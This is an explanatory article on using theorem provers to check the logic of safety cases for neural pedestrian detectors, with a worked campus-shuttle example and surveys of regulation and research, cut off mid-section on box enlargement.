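# Machine-checked logic in safety arguments for neural perception systems

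## What is a safety case, and who asks for one for a perception system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and makers of self-driving vehicles now write them too. The developer assembles the case. An evaluator, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, reads it and decides whether the system may go into service. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about security and similar properties.

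*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the structured safety case to the 1970s, when developers were newly required to explain how the design and all the checks and tests combine to make the system safe. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) attributes the change to investigations of disasters in which the older approach, where the developer follows a standard and documents having done so, seemed to have failed. Rushby regards the two approaches as closely related, because the committee behind a standard has in effect worked out a generic safety case but publishes only the list of evidence to produce, not the argument. A safety case written for one system can fit it closely and leaves room for new designs, but it lacks the collective experience behind a standard. Rushby reports one practitioner's fear that regimes without a strong safety culture "would accept almost any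 safety case" after probing some minor details.

That worry is strongest where a system has unfamiliar parts, such as a neural network that perceives the world. In a self-driving vehicle, the perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which the rest of the vehicle acts on. Some researchers propose formalising safety cases, which means translating their claims into symbols that a machine can reason about. Proof-checking software called a theorem prover can then test whether the top claim follows from the claims beneath it. The researchers hope this will expose missing claims that a reader of the prose would supply without noticing.

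### A small case for a campus shuttle

Suppose that a university wants to run a driverless shuttle across its campus. The shuttle may drive only in daylight and dry weather, on mapped campus roads, at up to 25 kilometres per hour. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. A much simplified safety case for one pedestrian crossing might look like this:

- Top claim: within the ODD, the shuttle stops before it reaches any pedestrian on the crossing.
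  - Detection sub-claim: the detector reports every pedestrian who is on the crossing when the shuttle is 30 metres away. Evidence: results on a test set of camera images.
  - Braking sub-claim: whenever the detector reports a pedestrian on the crossing, the control software orders full braking at once and holds it. Evidence: a code review and software tests.
  - Stopping sub-claim: from any speed that the ODD allows, the shuttle stops within 20 metres of that order. Evidence: brake tests on a track.
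  - Assumption: the shuttle never drives outside its ODD.

A real case is far larger, and engineers usually draw it as a tree. The two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), differ mostly in vocabulary.

| Part of the case | GSN term | CAE term | In the shuttle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Goal | Claim | The shuttle stops within 20 metres |
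| The reason why lower statements support a higher one | Strategy | Argument | Detecting, braking and stopping make up the whole manoeuvre |
| A record of observations | Solution | Evidence | The brake test report |
| A condition on which a step relies | Assumption | Side claim | The shuttle never drives outside its ODD |

Formal logic needs the full CAE definitions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule that leads from what people already know or assume to the claim, and evidence is an artefact that establishes facts they can trust.

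Neither notation guarantees good reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in some early interpretations, a line between two boxes meant only that the case for the upper claim broke down into cases for the lower ones. It did not mean that the lower claims together were enough to establish the upper one.

### Does the top claim follow?

In the shuttle case, every sub-claim can hold and the shuttle can still hit someone. The safety claim seems to follow because the detector reports the pedestrian at 30 metres and the shuttle needs 20 metres to stop, leaving 10 to spare. But a student might step off the kerb when the shuttle is only 8 metres away. The detector has reported everyone who was on the crossing when the shuttle was 30 metres away, and it reports the student too. The software brakes at once and the brakes perform as they did on the track, but the shuttle still needs 20 metres to stop,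 so it hits the student.

Logicians call such an imagined situation a countermodel. In it, all the premises (the statements the argument takes as given) are true but the conclusion is false. One countermodel is enough to show that an argument is not valid, because in a valid argument the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

This argument becomes valid with the extra sub-claim that nobody steps onto the crossing once the shuttle is within 30 metres. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an addition a side claim. The argument is still not sound, because a sound argument also needs true premises, and on a real campus people do walk out in front of buses. So the engineers have to make a change, such as lowering the shuttle's speed near the crossing or extending the detector's task to people still on the pavement, and then rewrite the case.

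The example is deliberately easy, and most readers would spot the student without help from logic. The same kind of omission is much harder to see in a case with hundreds of claims written by several teams.

### Deductive steps inside, inductive steps at the edge

A step in an argument is deductive when the sub-claims guarantee the parent claim, as in the repaired shuttle argument. A step is inductive when the sub-claims strongly support the parent claim but don't guarantee it. For example, one might infer that a detector will find every pedestrian on the crossing next year because it found every pedestrian in 5,000 test images, but it is still logically possible for the detector to miss one.

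According to *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), Rushby has proposed that the interior steps of a safety case, where claims break down into sub-claims, should all be deductive. He would allow inductive reasoning only at the leaves of the tree, where evidence directly supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby take a slightly softer position and want reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

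Their reason is practical. A reviewer who is uneasy about an inductive interior step has no specific statement to question. In a deductive step, every doubt must concern a particular statement, and someone must provide evidence for that statement. For example, an argument might list hazards and show that the design handles each one. This doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the list may be incomplete. Adding the side claim that the list contains every relevant hazard makes the step deductive, and the hazard analysis must then support that claim. Early in development, nobody can supply and support every such claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side claim that amounts to "something missing here". It has no supporting evidence and stays in the case as a reminder of the gap.

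None of this makes the uncertainty smaller. It collects the uncertainty in the leaves, and for a perception component that means a great deal of it sits in one place, between the test results and the detection claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask more of this step than that the evidence fit the claim. The evidence should also be unlikely to turn up if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, needs two numbers: the probability *p* of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability *q* of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is their difference divided by their sum:

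$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for counter-evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, the claim is that the shuttle's detector finds pedestrians throughout the ODD, and the evidence is a good score on images taken at midday. A detector that satisfies the claim would get this score with probability 0.98. But a detector that fails when the sun is low would probably also do well at midday, say with probability 0.90. The measure is then 0.08 / 1.88, or about 0.04, so the score is almost no evidence for the claim. If the test also included images with low sun, and the bad detector would pass with a probability of only 0.10, the measure would rise to about 0.81. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. They think that "low", "medium" and "high" already bring most of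 the benefit.

Lee and colleagues are more doubtful that the classical deductive form suits AI. They argue that safety cases in aerospace or nuclear power depend on precise specifications and predictable components, whereas the abilities of a large AI model become known only after training. They want to use statistical and other non-deductive reasoning alongside deduction. Their main subject is generative AI, but their point about specifications also applies to a pedestrian detector. Their point about abilities does not, because a detector has one narrow task and its developers can freeze it before release. The point about specifications is compatible with Rushby's scheme, which allows statistical reasoning at the leaves, though it suggests that the argument for a neural network will depend mostly on those leaves.

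### How a detector learns what a pedestrian is

Developers build a pedestrian detector by training a neural network on examples. They collect camera images, often hundreds of thousands, and annotators draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person. Sometimes software draws the boxes and people correct them. These annotations are the labels. During training, the network takes in an image and outputs its own boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss function turns the mismatch between these boxes and the labels into a single number. An optimisation algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to reduce this number, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights.

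Developers score the detector by running it on labelled images that they kept out of training. A predicted box usually counts as matching a labelled one if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold such as 0.5. A labelled person without a match is a false negative, and a predicted box without a match is a false positive. Suppose that the test images contain 1,000 labelled pedestrians and the detector outputs 1,020 boxes, of which 970 match. Its recall is 97% (970 of 1,000 people found), and its precision is about 95% (970 of 1,020 boxes correct). Developers can trade precision for recall by lowering the confidence score that a box needs to count as a detection, which means fewer missed people but more unnecessary braking.

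Such scores weight every miss equally, which a safety case cannot do. Salay and colleagues point out that a missed object close to the vehicle may be hazardous, while the same miss far away is harmless. They also use an earlier template for autonomous vehicles to show how wide the gap between a score and a safety claim can be. The template's sample claim about the whole system was that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. Its sample claim about one component was that the component correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not include the reasoning needed to get from the component claim to the system claim.

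The ground truth is what is really in the scene. Salay and colleagues write it as a function *T* that assigns the correct output to every possible input. The detector is another function, *C*, meant to approximate *T*, and a misperception is any input *x* for which *C(x)* differs from *T(x)*. Nobody has *T*. Developers have labels for a finite number of images, and some of the labels are wrong. If an annotator and the detector both overlook a man standing in deep shadow, the test records no error.

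Engineers can often write *T* down for ordinary software. For example, "return the same items in ascending order" defines the correct output of a sorting routine for every input. There is no equally complete definition of "pedestrian". "A person on foot" leaves out a wheelchair user and a child in a pushchair, and it is unclear whether it covers someone pushing a bicycle. With a broader definition, we would have to decide whether to count mannequins, reflections in shop windows and the life-sized figure on the side of a bus. Even if we agreed on all of these, that would not be enough, because the detector's input is pixels. One colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of more than six million numbers, and a complete specification would have to state which possible lists show a pedestrian, and where.

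Salay and colleagues remark that this difficulty is why developers use machine learning for the task. It also limits what anyone can formally verify about the network. Partial requirements are possible. For example, Salay and colleagues quote a requirement from earlier work that a pedestrian detector must determine a pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres. The distance is precise, but the requirement presupposes that someone can say who counts as a pedestrian and where that person actually is.

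### What the rules for cars require

Several of the standards and regulations that apply to perception systems in late 2026 require a safety argument, and the automotive ones have the strongest requirements. None of these standards or regulations appears to require a machine check of the argument's logic.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. It requires a safety case, and MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) recounts that MISRA, a British-based industry group, published guidelines for writing that case in 2019. A detector can also miss a pedestrian when all its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of that sort and requires the manufacturer to argue from analysis and testing that the remaining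 risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles, including on the assurance argument for an AI component. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional form that ISO later reviews. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), centres on the safety case and lists at length the topics that the case for an autonomous product has to address. Under all four documents, human assessors judge the argument.

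The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two texts with a shared technical core. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and the European Union and Japan are among those expected to. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States and China, is a template that each country may turn into national law. Under both, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must document this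 in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case.

The binding text, provisionally Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's parties that they have six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected start, about a month after the vote.

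Much will depend on the quality of the arguments that manufacturers submit. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists submission of a "valid Safety Case" among the requirements. It does not define "valid", and nothing in the notice suggests that the word refers to logical validity. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make the guidance's examples optional and have each case assessed on its own merits. The only check on the argument described in these accounts is human review.

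### What the rules for aircraft require

Aviation certifies software mainly through the older, standards-based approach. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for airborne software, 71 of them at the most critical level. The applicant shows that the software meets each objective and that requirements, code and tests all trace to one another. This matches Rushby's account of standards-based certification, in which an argument connects the objectives to safety but the applicant never has to write that argument down.

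DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets applicants use formal methods (mathematical analysis of requirements, designs or code) in place of some reviews and tests. Aviation authorities have thus accepted machine-checked proofs as evidence for years. Those proofs concern whether the software meets its requirements. DO-333 does not require a machine-checked argument that meeting the requirements makes the aircraft safe.

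A trained network fits this scheme badly, because nobody can trace its weights back to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes this gap in slides about a standard that the two bodies are drafting together. The standard would apply to the machine-learning parts and leave DO-178C in place for the conventional software around them. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning once in service, and only functions up to development assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most demanding. A detector whose failure could bring down an aircraft would therefore be out of scope. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

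The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules and has proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", which tie in with the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal, number 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second was due in 2026. In September 2026 the agency was still working out how to apply the framework to individual parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new issue of its AI concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations with no human present. In a 2026 paper addressed to aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the safety risk, including evidence about the data behind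 a system, its expected performance and human oversight.

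## How does a theorem prover check a safety argument?

None of these rules prescribes a way to check an argument by machine, so the methods come from research groups, which use theorem provers in different ways. In some schemes, the prover checks the steps from sub-claims to claims. In others, it proves facts about a piece of software, and people use those facts in a safety case that they otherwise write by hand.

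In either role, a theorem prover works only on statements in its own formal language. The user supplies definitions, premises and a statement to prove. The user or an automatic search then applies rules of logic that replace this statement with simpler ones, until each of them matches a premise or a theorem that the prover has already checked. Any statement left over is an open goal, which in a safety argument can point to a sub-claim that nobody wrote down.

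### Claims about every member of a set

One of the simplest schemes comes from the University of Toronto. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, allow only claims of one form. A claim consists of a set *X* and a property *P*, and it means that every member of *X* has *P*:

$$\forall x \in X,\ P(x)$$

For the shuttle's detection sub-claim, *X* could be the set of all situations in the ODD in which a pedestrian is on the crossing when the shuttle is 30 metres away. *P* would be the property that the detector reports that pedestrian. A decomposition replaces a claim *C* with a list of sub-claims. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the condition for a deductive step becomes:

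$$(C_1 \land C_2 \land \dots \land C_n) \Rightarrow C$$

Engineers can break up such a claim in two ways. In a property decomposition, they keep *X* and replace *P* with several smaller properties. For example, they might replace "the detector reports the pedestrian in time" with "the detector reports the pedestrian" and "every report reaches the brakes within 100 milliseconds". The step is deductive if anything that has all the smaller properties must also have the original one. In this example, that depends on what "in time" means, so the engineers would have to define the phrase before they could prove the step.

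A domain decomposition keeps *P* and divides *X* into parts, with one sub-claim for each part. Murphy and colleagues proved a theorem in Lean for each kind of decomposition. The theorem for domain decomposition has an additional condition, completeness, which requires the parts to cover all of *X*.

$$X \subseteq X_1 \cup X_2 \cup \dots \cup X_n$$

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) give the short proof in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. By completeness, any member *x* of *X* lies in at least one part, say *X<sub>k</sub>*. By the sub-claim for that part, all its members have *P*, so *x* has *P*. Since this holds for every *x* in *X*, the original claim is true. The parts may overlap or contain things outside *X*, as long as together they include every member of *X*.

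Once Lean has checked the theorem, engineers who divide a claim in this way don't have to prove it again. They only have to show that their parts cover their set.

### The missing dusk

Suppose that the university wants to run the shuttle in the evening too, and extends the ODD to all lighting. The engineers now want to claim that the detector reports pedestrians in all lighting, and they have test results from day and night. They define day as the time when the sun is above the horizon, and night as the time when it is more than 6 degrees below. Let *s(x)* be the height of the sun in degrees in situation *x*. The argument is then:

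- Claim: for every *x* in *X*, the detector reports the pedestrian.
  - Day sub-claim: the detector does so for every *x* in *X* with *s(x)* > 0.
  - Night sub-claim: the detector does so for every *x* in *X* with *s(x)* < −6.

To use the theorem, the engineers must prove that every *x* in *X* belongs to one of the two parts. A statement that a prover requires in this way is called a proof obligation. The natural way to prove this one is to take an arbitrary *x*, suppose that it is not in the day part, and try to show that it is in the night part. The attempt gets stuck at an open goal like this, with the known facts on top and the statement still to prove after the ⊢ sign:

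```
x ∈ X
s(x) ≤ 0
⊢ s(x) < −6
```

The premises do not imply one inequality from the other. When the sun is 3 degrees below the horizon, at dusk or dawn, the known facts hold and the goal is false, so this case is a countermodel. The engineers add a dusk sub-claim for −6 ≤ *s(x)* ≤ 0, and the proof succeeds because every number satisfies one of the three conditions. If they had written < instead of ≤ in the dusk condition, the prover would have rejected the argument because it omitted exactly −6 and 0 degrees, even though those two angles make no practical difference.

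The new sub-claim has no evidence yet, because nobody has tested the detector at dusk. The team must either collect images at dusk and dawn or keep the shuttle off the road at those times.

The prover checks only that the argument covers the conditions the engineers listed. If they had declared lighting to be a type with just two values, day and night, the completeness proof would have succeeded without any mention of dusk. Measuring the height of the sun avoids that mistake but allows others. A pedestrian in a dark underpass at noon counts as a day case, and one with headlights shining from behind may count as a night case. Lean can't check whether the day and night test images include such scenes.

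### Working without writing Lean

Few safety engineers know Lean, so in 2021 Murphy and colleagues connected Lean to MMINT-A, their tool for managing safety cases together with models of the system. The user draws the system as a labelled transition system, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another, and MMINT-A translates the diagram into Lean. To state a property, the user picks one of about 30 patterns from a catalogue, such as "*Q* never happens unless *P* has happened first", and fills in the events. MMINT-A then writes the Lean code for the property.

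Next, a program searches for a proof that the decomposition is deductive. Because the properties come from a fixed catalogue, the researchers could prove useful lemmas in advance, such as that the order of events is transitive. For example, if a vending machine never serves a drink before someone has paid, and never restarts before it has served a drink, then it never restarts before someone has paid. The program recognises the pattern, looks for sub-claims of the right form and applies the lemma.

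The theorem prover returns a complete or partial proof. A partial proof is harder to interpret than the failure at dusk, where a specific angle was a counterexample to the argument. The decomposition may have a gap, or it may be valid for a reason that isn't available to the search, and someone who understands the logic still has to determine which.

This approach suits the shuttle's braking sub-claim, because "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, full braking follows" describes the order of events in control software. It doesn't suit the detection sub-claim, because nobody can draw a network with millions of weights as a readable diagram of states, and such a diagram would still omit the street the detector observes.

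The Toronto group later developed the approach into a tool called ForeMoSt, which also supports other types of model. The group used case studies from the research literature to show that engineers could use the tool to check and extend published safety cases, and that it could handle large system models. These studies are good evidence that the method is workable, but they don't show how many mistakes the tool would catch in a case that competent reviewers had already read.

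Murphy and colleagues look for the parts of a safety case that are already deductive, though usually not labelled as such, and check those. They consider formalising the whole case neither realistic nor desirable, because people with different backgrounds must be able to read it and most of its reasoning is inductive.

### Where the evidence enters the logic

In a 2025 article, Murphy and colleagues build a case from three kinds of element: claims that still lack support, claims with evidence attached, and claims that break down into smaller cases. They call a case "supported" if every decomposition is deductive and every item of evidence is adequate for its claim. They prove that the top claim of any supported case is true.

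For a perception component, the safety argument depends mostly on whether the evidence is adequate. Murphy and colleagues assume that someone can always decide this, by hand or automatically, and they put no conditions on how. If an assessor accepts 5,000 test images as adequate evidence that the detector reports every pedestrian, that claim counts as true in the logic. The assessor has made the inductive inference from the images to the road as a yes-or-no decision outside the proof.

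Engineers can make part of that decision explicit. Murphy and colleagues propose a template for claims that rest on an analysis tool, with sub-claims about the tool's input, its output and the tool itself. Their example uses a model checker, which is software that explores every possible run of a model. The claim is that whenever the model raises an alarm, it later reaches a safe state. The argument needs three sub-claims:

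- The formal specification given to the model checker correctly expresses this requirement.
- The model checker found no violation.
- When the model checker finds no violation, no run of the model violates the specification.

A side condition also requires the model in the claim to be the same model that the tool analysed. Teams revise models after analysing them, so they could otherwise rely on an outdated analysis. The equivalent mistake for a detector would be to support a claim about the current network with test results from before its last retraining.

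*PLACIDUS* (2024), a forerunner of this work, has a similar argument with one more sub-claim, that the model represents how the real system behaves. The 2025 example doesn't need this sub-claim because its top claim is only about the model. Both arguments are deductive, and a prover would accept both. But a reader who sees only the word "verified" beside the 2025 argument could easily mistake it for a result about the real system.

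### One argument for many variants

*PLACIDUS* acknowledges that formalising an argument and verifying each step takes considerable effort. That effort multiplies when a manufacturer sells many variants of a product. A product with *n* optional features has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> variants, so 20 options can produce more than a million. Murphy and colleagues therefore write one safety case for the whole family and label each element with the variants it applies to.

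Suppose that some of the university's shuttles have an infrared camera, and that the night sub-claim relies on it. The engineers label this sub-claim "infrared". In a shuttle without the camera the sub-claim disappears, night is uncovered, and the completeness condition fails. The check should discover this without going through the variants one by one. Murphy and colleagues require that a check on the whole family agree with a separate check on each variant. If *f* is the ordinary check, *f*<sup>↑</sup> the version for families, **x** the family and *c* one permitted choice of features, the condition is:

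$$f^{\uparrow}(\mathbf{x})|_c = f(\mathbf{x}|_c)$$

The vertical bar means "pick out the variant with features *c*". On the left, the engineers check the family and then look up the result for one variant. On the right, they pick out the variant first and check it alone.

The article also extends the method to identify which parts of the argument need revision when a product changes, and for which variants. Murphy and colleagues built this analysis into their tool and tried it on a family of medical devices. Such an analysis could flag a detector's old test results after retraining, if the engineers had recorded that those results depend on the network. They would still need new tests to show whether the retrained network detects pedestrians.

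### Proving requirements for a locked door

In work with Isabelle, another theorem prover, the safety argument also addresses how the model differs from the real system. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a language for writing an assurance case as a document that Isabelle processes. SACM is a standard format that unifies GSN, CAE and other notations. A user writes the claims in English and links them to each other, to reports and to theorems that Isabelle has proved.

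Their main example is Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area and has long served as a benchmark for formal methods. A visitor presents a card. The system checks the certificates on it, reads a fingerprint if necessary, and unlocks the door once the visitor has removed the card. This is a security case, but the form of the argument would be the same for safety. To argue that Tokeneer meets a requirement, Foster and colleagues start from an existing pattern with three sub-claims:

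- People have validated the formal model as a description of the system.
- The formal requirement correctly expresses the requirement in English.
- The formal model satisfies the formal requirement.

Isabelle proves only that the model satisfies the formal requirement. Human reviewers usually validate the model and check the translation of the requirement. Under DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, reviewers likewise decide whether certain requirements are the right ones. In the Tokeneer document, the claim that the formal requirement is a correct translation is labeled "assumed".

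The model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations. Foster and colleagues proved three of Tokeneer's six security requirements. The hardest to prove was that the door unlocks only for someone with the right credentials. They first calculated the exact conditions under which one step of the system can unlock a locked door. For an ordinary visitor, the system must be in a state called "waitingRemoveTokenSuccess" and the card must be gone. These conditions don't include a fingerprint check, so to finish the proof, they needed to know that the system can reach that state only if it has a valid fingerprint or a valid authorisation certificate, which allows the visitor to skip the fingerprint check.

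The original specification did not contain that statement, so Foster and colleagues had to add it as an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever the system does. They also added an invariant that an administrator's role in the system matches the role on their card. They then proved that Tokeneer's operations preserve these invariants, so the gap was in the written argument rather than in the design.

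In this real case, a proof exposed missing sub-claims in a system that had already passed an independent security evaluation. Tokeneer's original developers had already acknowledged that some invariants were missing or too weak, but decided that adding them would take a lot of time and add little assurance. Foster and colleagues could do the work later partly because automatic proof had improved greatly.

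They had less success with the requirement that the door may unlock automatically only at or close to the visitor's permitted hours. The benchmark's formal version of this requirement concerns a step during which the system's internal clock does not change, so an invariant about time is trivially true. Foster and colleagues could not prove the requirement while staying faithful to that version. A repair would have to include the operation that updates the clock, which would make the proof considerably longer. The fault was in the translation from English, and the correctness of that translation is an assumption of the argument for the door's credentials.

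That assumption would be harder to defend for a pedestrian detector. The Tokeneer reviewers can compare a formula about certificates with a precise English sentence about certificates. Reviewers of a detector would have no such sentence, because nobody can specify which images contain a pedestrian.

Isabelle's check of the assurance case itself is narrower than the Toronto check. It confirms that every linked item exists and has the right type. For example, an evidence link must lead from an item of evidence to a claim. If an edit breaks a proof, errors appear wherever the case relies on it. But Isabelle treats the English claims as text and does not test whether one follows from others. In the published case's diagram, the claim that Isabelle has verified the formal requirement supports the claim that Tokeneer meets the requirement. In the Isabelle version, the link runs the opposite way,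 and the explanation describes the first claim as the conclusion. Isabelle reports no error because both ends of the link are claims. A human reader can guess what the link means, but a check of whether the conclusion follows would depend on the link's direction.

### Removing a premise to see what breaks

Rushby proposed giving the prover the safety argument itself, with fewer restrictions on the form of the claims than in the Toronto scheme. In 2010 Rushby used the theorem prover PVS to formalise a small published example, a control system with three hazards. The main rule was that a system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate and the system handles every relevant hazard. Rushby expected such arguments to be large but logically simple, and PVS took only seconds to check this one. PVS has since also been used for an argument about a pedestrian detector.

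Rushby used a predicate called `good_doc` where the argument depends on human judgement. A reviewer who is satisfied with the hazard analysis adds `good_doc(hazard_doc)` to the premises. PVS can conclude that the three listed hazards are all the relevant ones only after this premise is added. The deduction is trivial, but it records that someone accepted the document and what follows from that acceptance. When the proof is complete, PVS can list the premises it used, so reviewers can see everything the conclusion depends on.

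Rushby deliberately left the identification of hazards out of the logic. He argues that no objective, external set of potential hazards exists, so a formula that defined the relevant hazards as the members of such a set that pass some test would give a false impression of completeness. The same objection applies to a list of lighting conditions.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, returned to the example and found a fault in it. One paragraph stated that the developers had built the two protection systems to particular integrity levels, which are grades of rigour in software development, but no other part of the argument used this fact. Rushby added a rule that connected the integrity levels to the severity of the hazards. He noticed the fault as soon as he began to formalise the argument, before PVS had checked anything, so some of the benefit of formalisation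 may come from the careful reading it requires.

The main proposal of 2013 was to let reviewers experiment. Rushby gives each premise *p* a switch *d*, which stands for a defeater, a doubt that would undermine part of the case if left unanswered. The premise then becomes:

$$\neg d \Rightarrow p$$

While *d* is false, the proof can use *p* as before. If a reviewer sets *d* to true, the whole formula is true whether or not *p* is, so the proof can no longer use it to derive *p*. The reviewer runs PVS again to see whether the system still counts as safe.

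In Rushby's example, the reviewers worry that two of the hazards might occur together. The argument then goes through several rounds:

| Change to the argument | Can PVS still prove safety? |
|---|---|
| Developers add the joint hazard, with a premise that handling each hazard separately is enough | Yes |
| Reviewers doubt this premise and switch it off | No |
| Developers add evidence that the combined protection worked in a similar earlier system | Yes |
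| Reviewers doubt the similarity and switch this off too | No |
| Reviewers accept that at least one of the two lines of support is good | Yes |

In a case with hundreds of premises, nobody could reliably track these consequences by hand. The experiment would also reveal a flaw in the argument if the shuttle's engineers switched off the detection sub-claim and PVS could still prove that the shuttle stops for pedestrians.

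The final round in the table deserves some suspicion because only the reviewers' judgement supports the assumption that restores the proof. They doubt each line of support, but assume that the two doubts can't both be justified. Rushby assumes that the two lines are independent, which a safety case would have to show. A pedestrian detector's test set and road trials, for example, might not be independent if both were recorded in summer, since neither would include low winter sun.

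### Turning proofs into safety cases

In *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, Basir, Denney and Fischer worked in the opposite direction, generating a safety case from a finished proof about software. They wanted to help engineers examine machine-generated proofs, which are often too long and technical for anyone to follow.

Their example came from an attitude control system, which controls the orientation of a craft. The proofs concerned initialisation safety, which means that a program never reads a variable before giving it a value. A tool called AutoCert analysed the code and produced proof obligations of this form:

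$$D \cup A \vdash (P \Rightarrow C)$$

Here *D* is the domain theory, a collection of general facts about topics such as arithmetic, arrays and matrices. *A* contains assumptions a safety engineer has written for this component, such as the physical units of its input signals. *P* describes what is true at a certain point in the program, and *C* is the condition that must hold there for the program to be safe.

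After the theorem prover Muscadet found a proof, the method turned each logical step into part of a GSN diagram. If Muscadet proved "*Q* and *R*" by proving *Q* and *R* separately, the diagram showed "*Q* and *R*" as a goal, with *Q* and *R* as separate goals beneath it. A direct conversion was too large for most practical uses because machine-made proofs contain many bookkeeping steps, so Basir and colleagues merged runs of these steps into single boxes.

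The treatment of assumptions was more useful. An automatic prover puts *D*, *A* and *P* into one large pool of premises and may use only a few of them. Basir and colleagues traced the proof upwards from its leaves and displayed the assumptions it depended on. In one diagram, an engineer could see that the proof relied on a particular number being an angular velocity, and could check that without understanding the rest of the proof.

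They were especially worried about assumptions that contradict each other. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose one premise in the shuttle case gives 20 metres as the longest possible stopping distance, while another records a test in which the shuttle took 26 metres to stop. A prover can derive from these premises that the shuttle never hits anyone, and also that it always does. Each step of the proof is correct, so a program that only rechecks the steps finds nothing wrong. Basir and colleagues regard errors in theorem provers as very rare, and errors in hand-written domain theories as much more common. Their diagrams show the assumptions to a human reader, who may notice the conflict. Rushby, whose switches let reviewers change the premises between runs, wants software to check for contradictions on every run.

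## What did a proof about a pedestrian detector find missing?

The detector argument that PVS checked comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a short safety argument for a modification to a pedestrian detector and translated it into logic. The top claim did not follow from the rest of the argument until they added a claim about the labels in the training data and a mathematical fact about boxes.

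### A better score can be less safe

Developers often judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the labeled box, which measures how well the two overlap. Cheng and colleagues argue that a higher IoU does not necessarily mean a safer prediction. They consider a vehicle whose motion planner, the software that chooses the path, treats everything outside the predicted boxes as free road and keeps no extra distance from the boxes.

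Suppose a label is 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. One detector predicts a box inside the label that has the same height but is only 40 pixels wide. Its IoU is 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.8, which most tests would count as a good detection. But the planner would treat a strip 10 pixels wide, with part of the person in it, as free road. Another detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 150 high around the whole label. A vehicle that stays out of this box can't hit the person, but the box's IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or about 0.33, so a test with the usual threshold of 0.5 would count it as a miss.

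The narrow box in this example might also be safe if the planner kept a generous distance from every box. For the planner without a margin, Cheng and colleagues replace the score with a yes-or-no criterion, under which a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box.

### Enlarging every box

Cheng and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a network good enough to meet this criterion. They cite a mean average precision of 78.5% for the best detectors of 2021 on COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. (Mean average precision combines precision and recall into one score out of 100%.) So they left the network as it was and changed how its output is processed.

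Most detectors already process their raw output. A network tends to draw several boxes around the same person, and a step called non-maximum suppression deletes the duplicates. Cheng and colleagues add a second post-processor after this step, which makes every remaining box larger. Engineers set it up once training is over:

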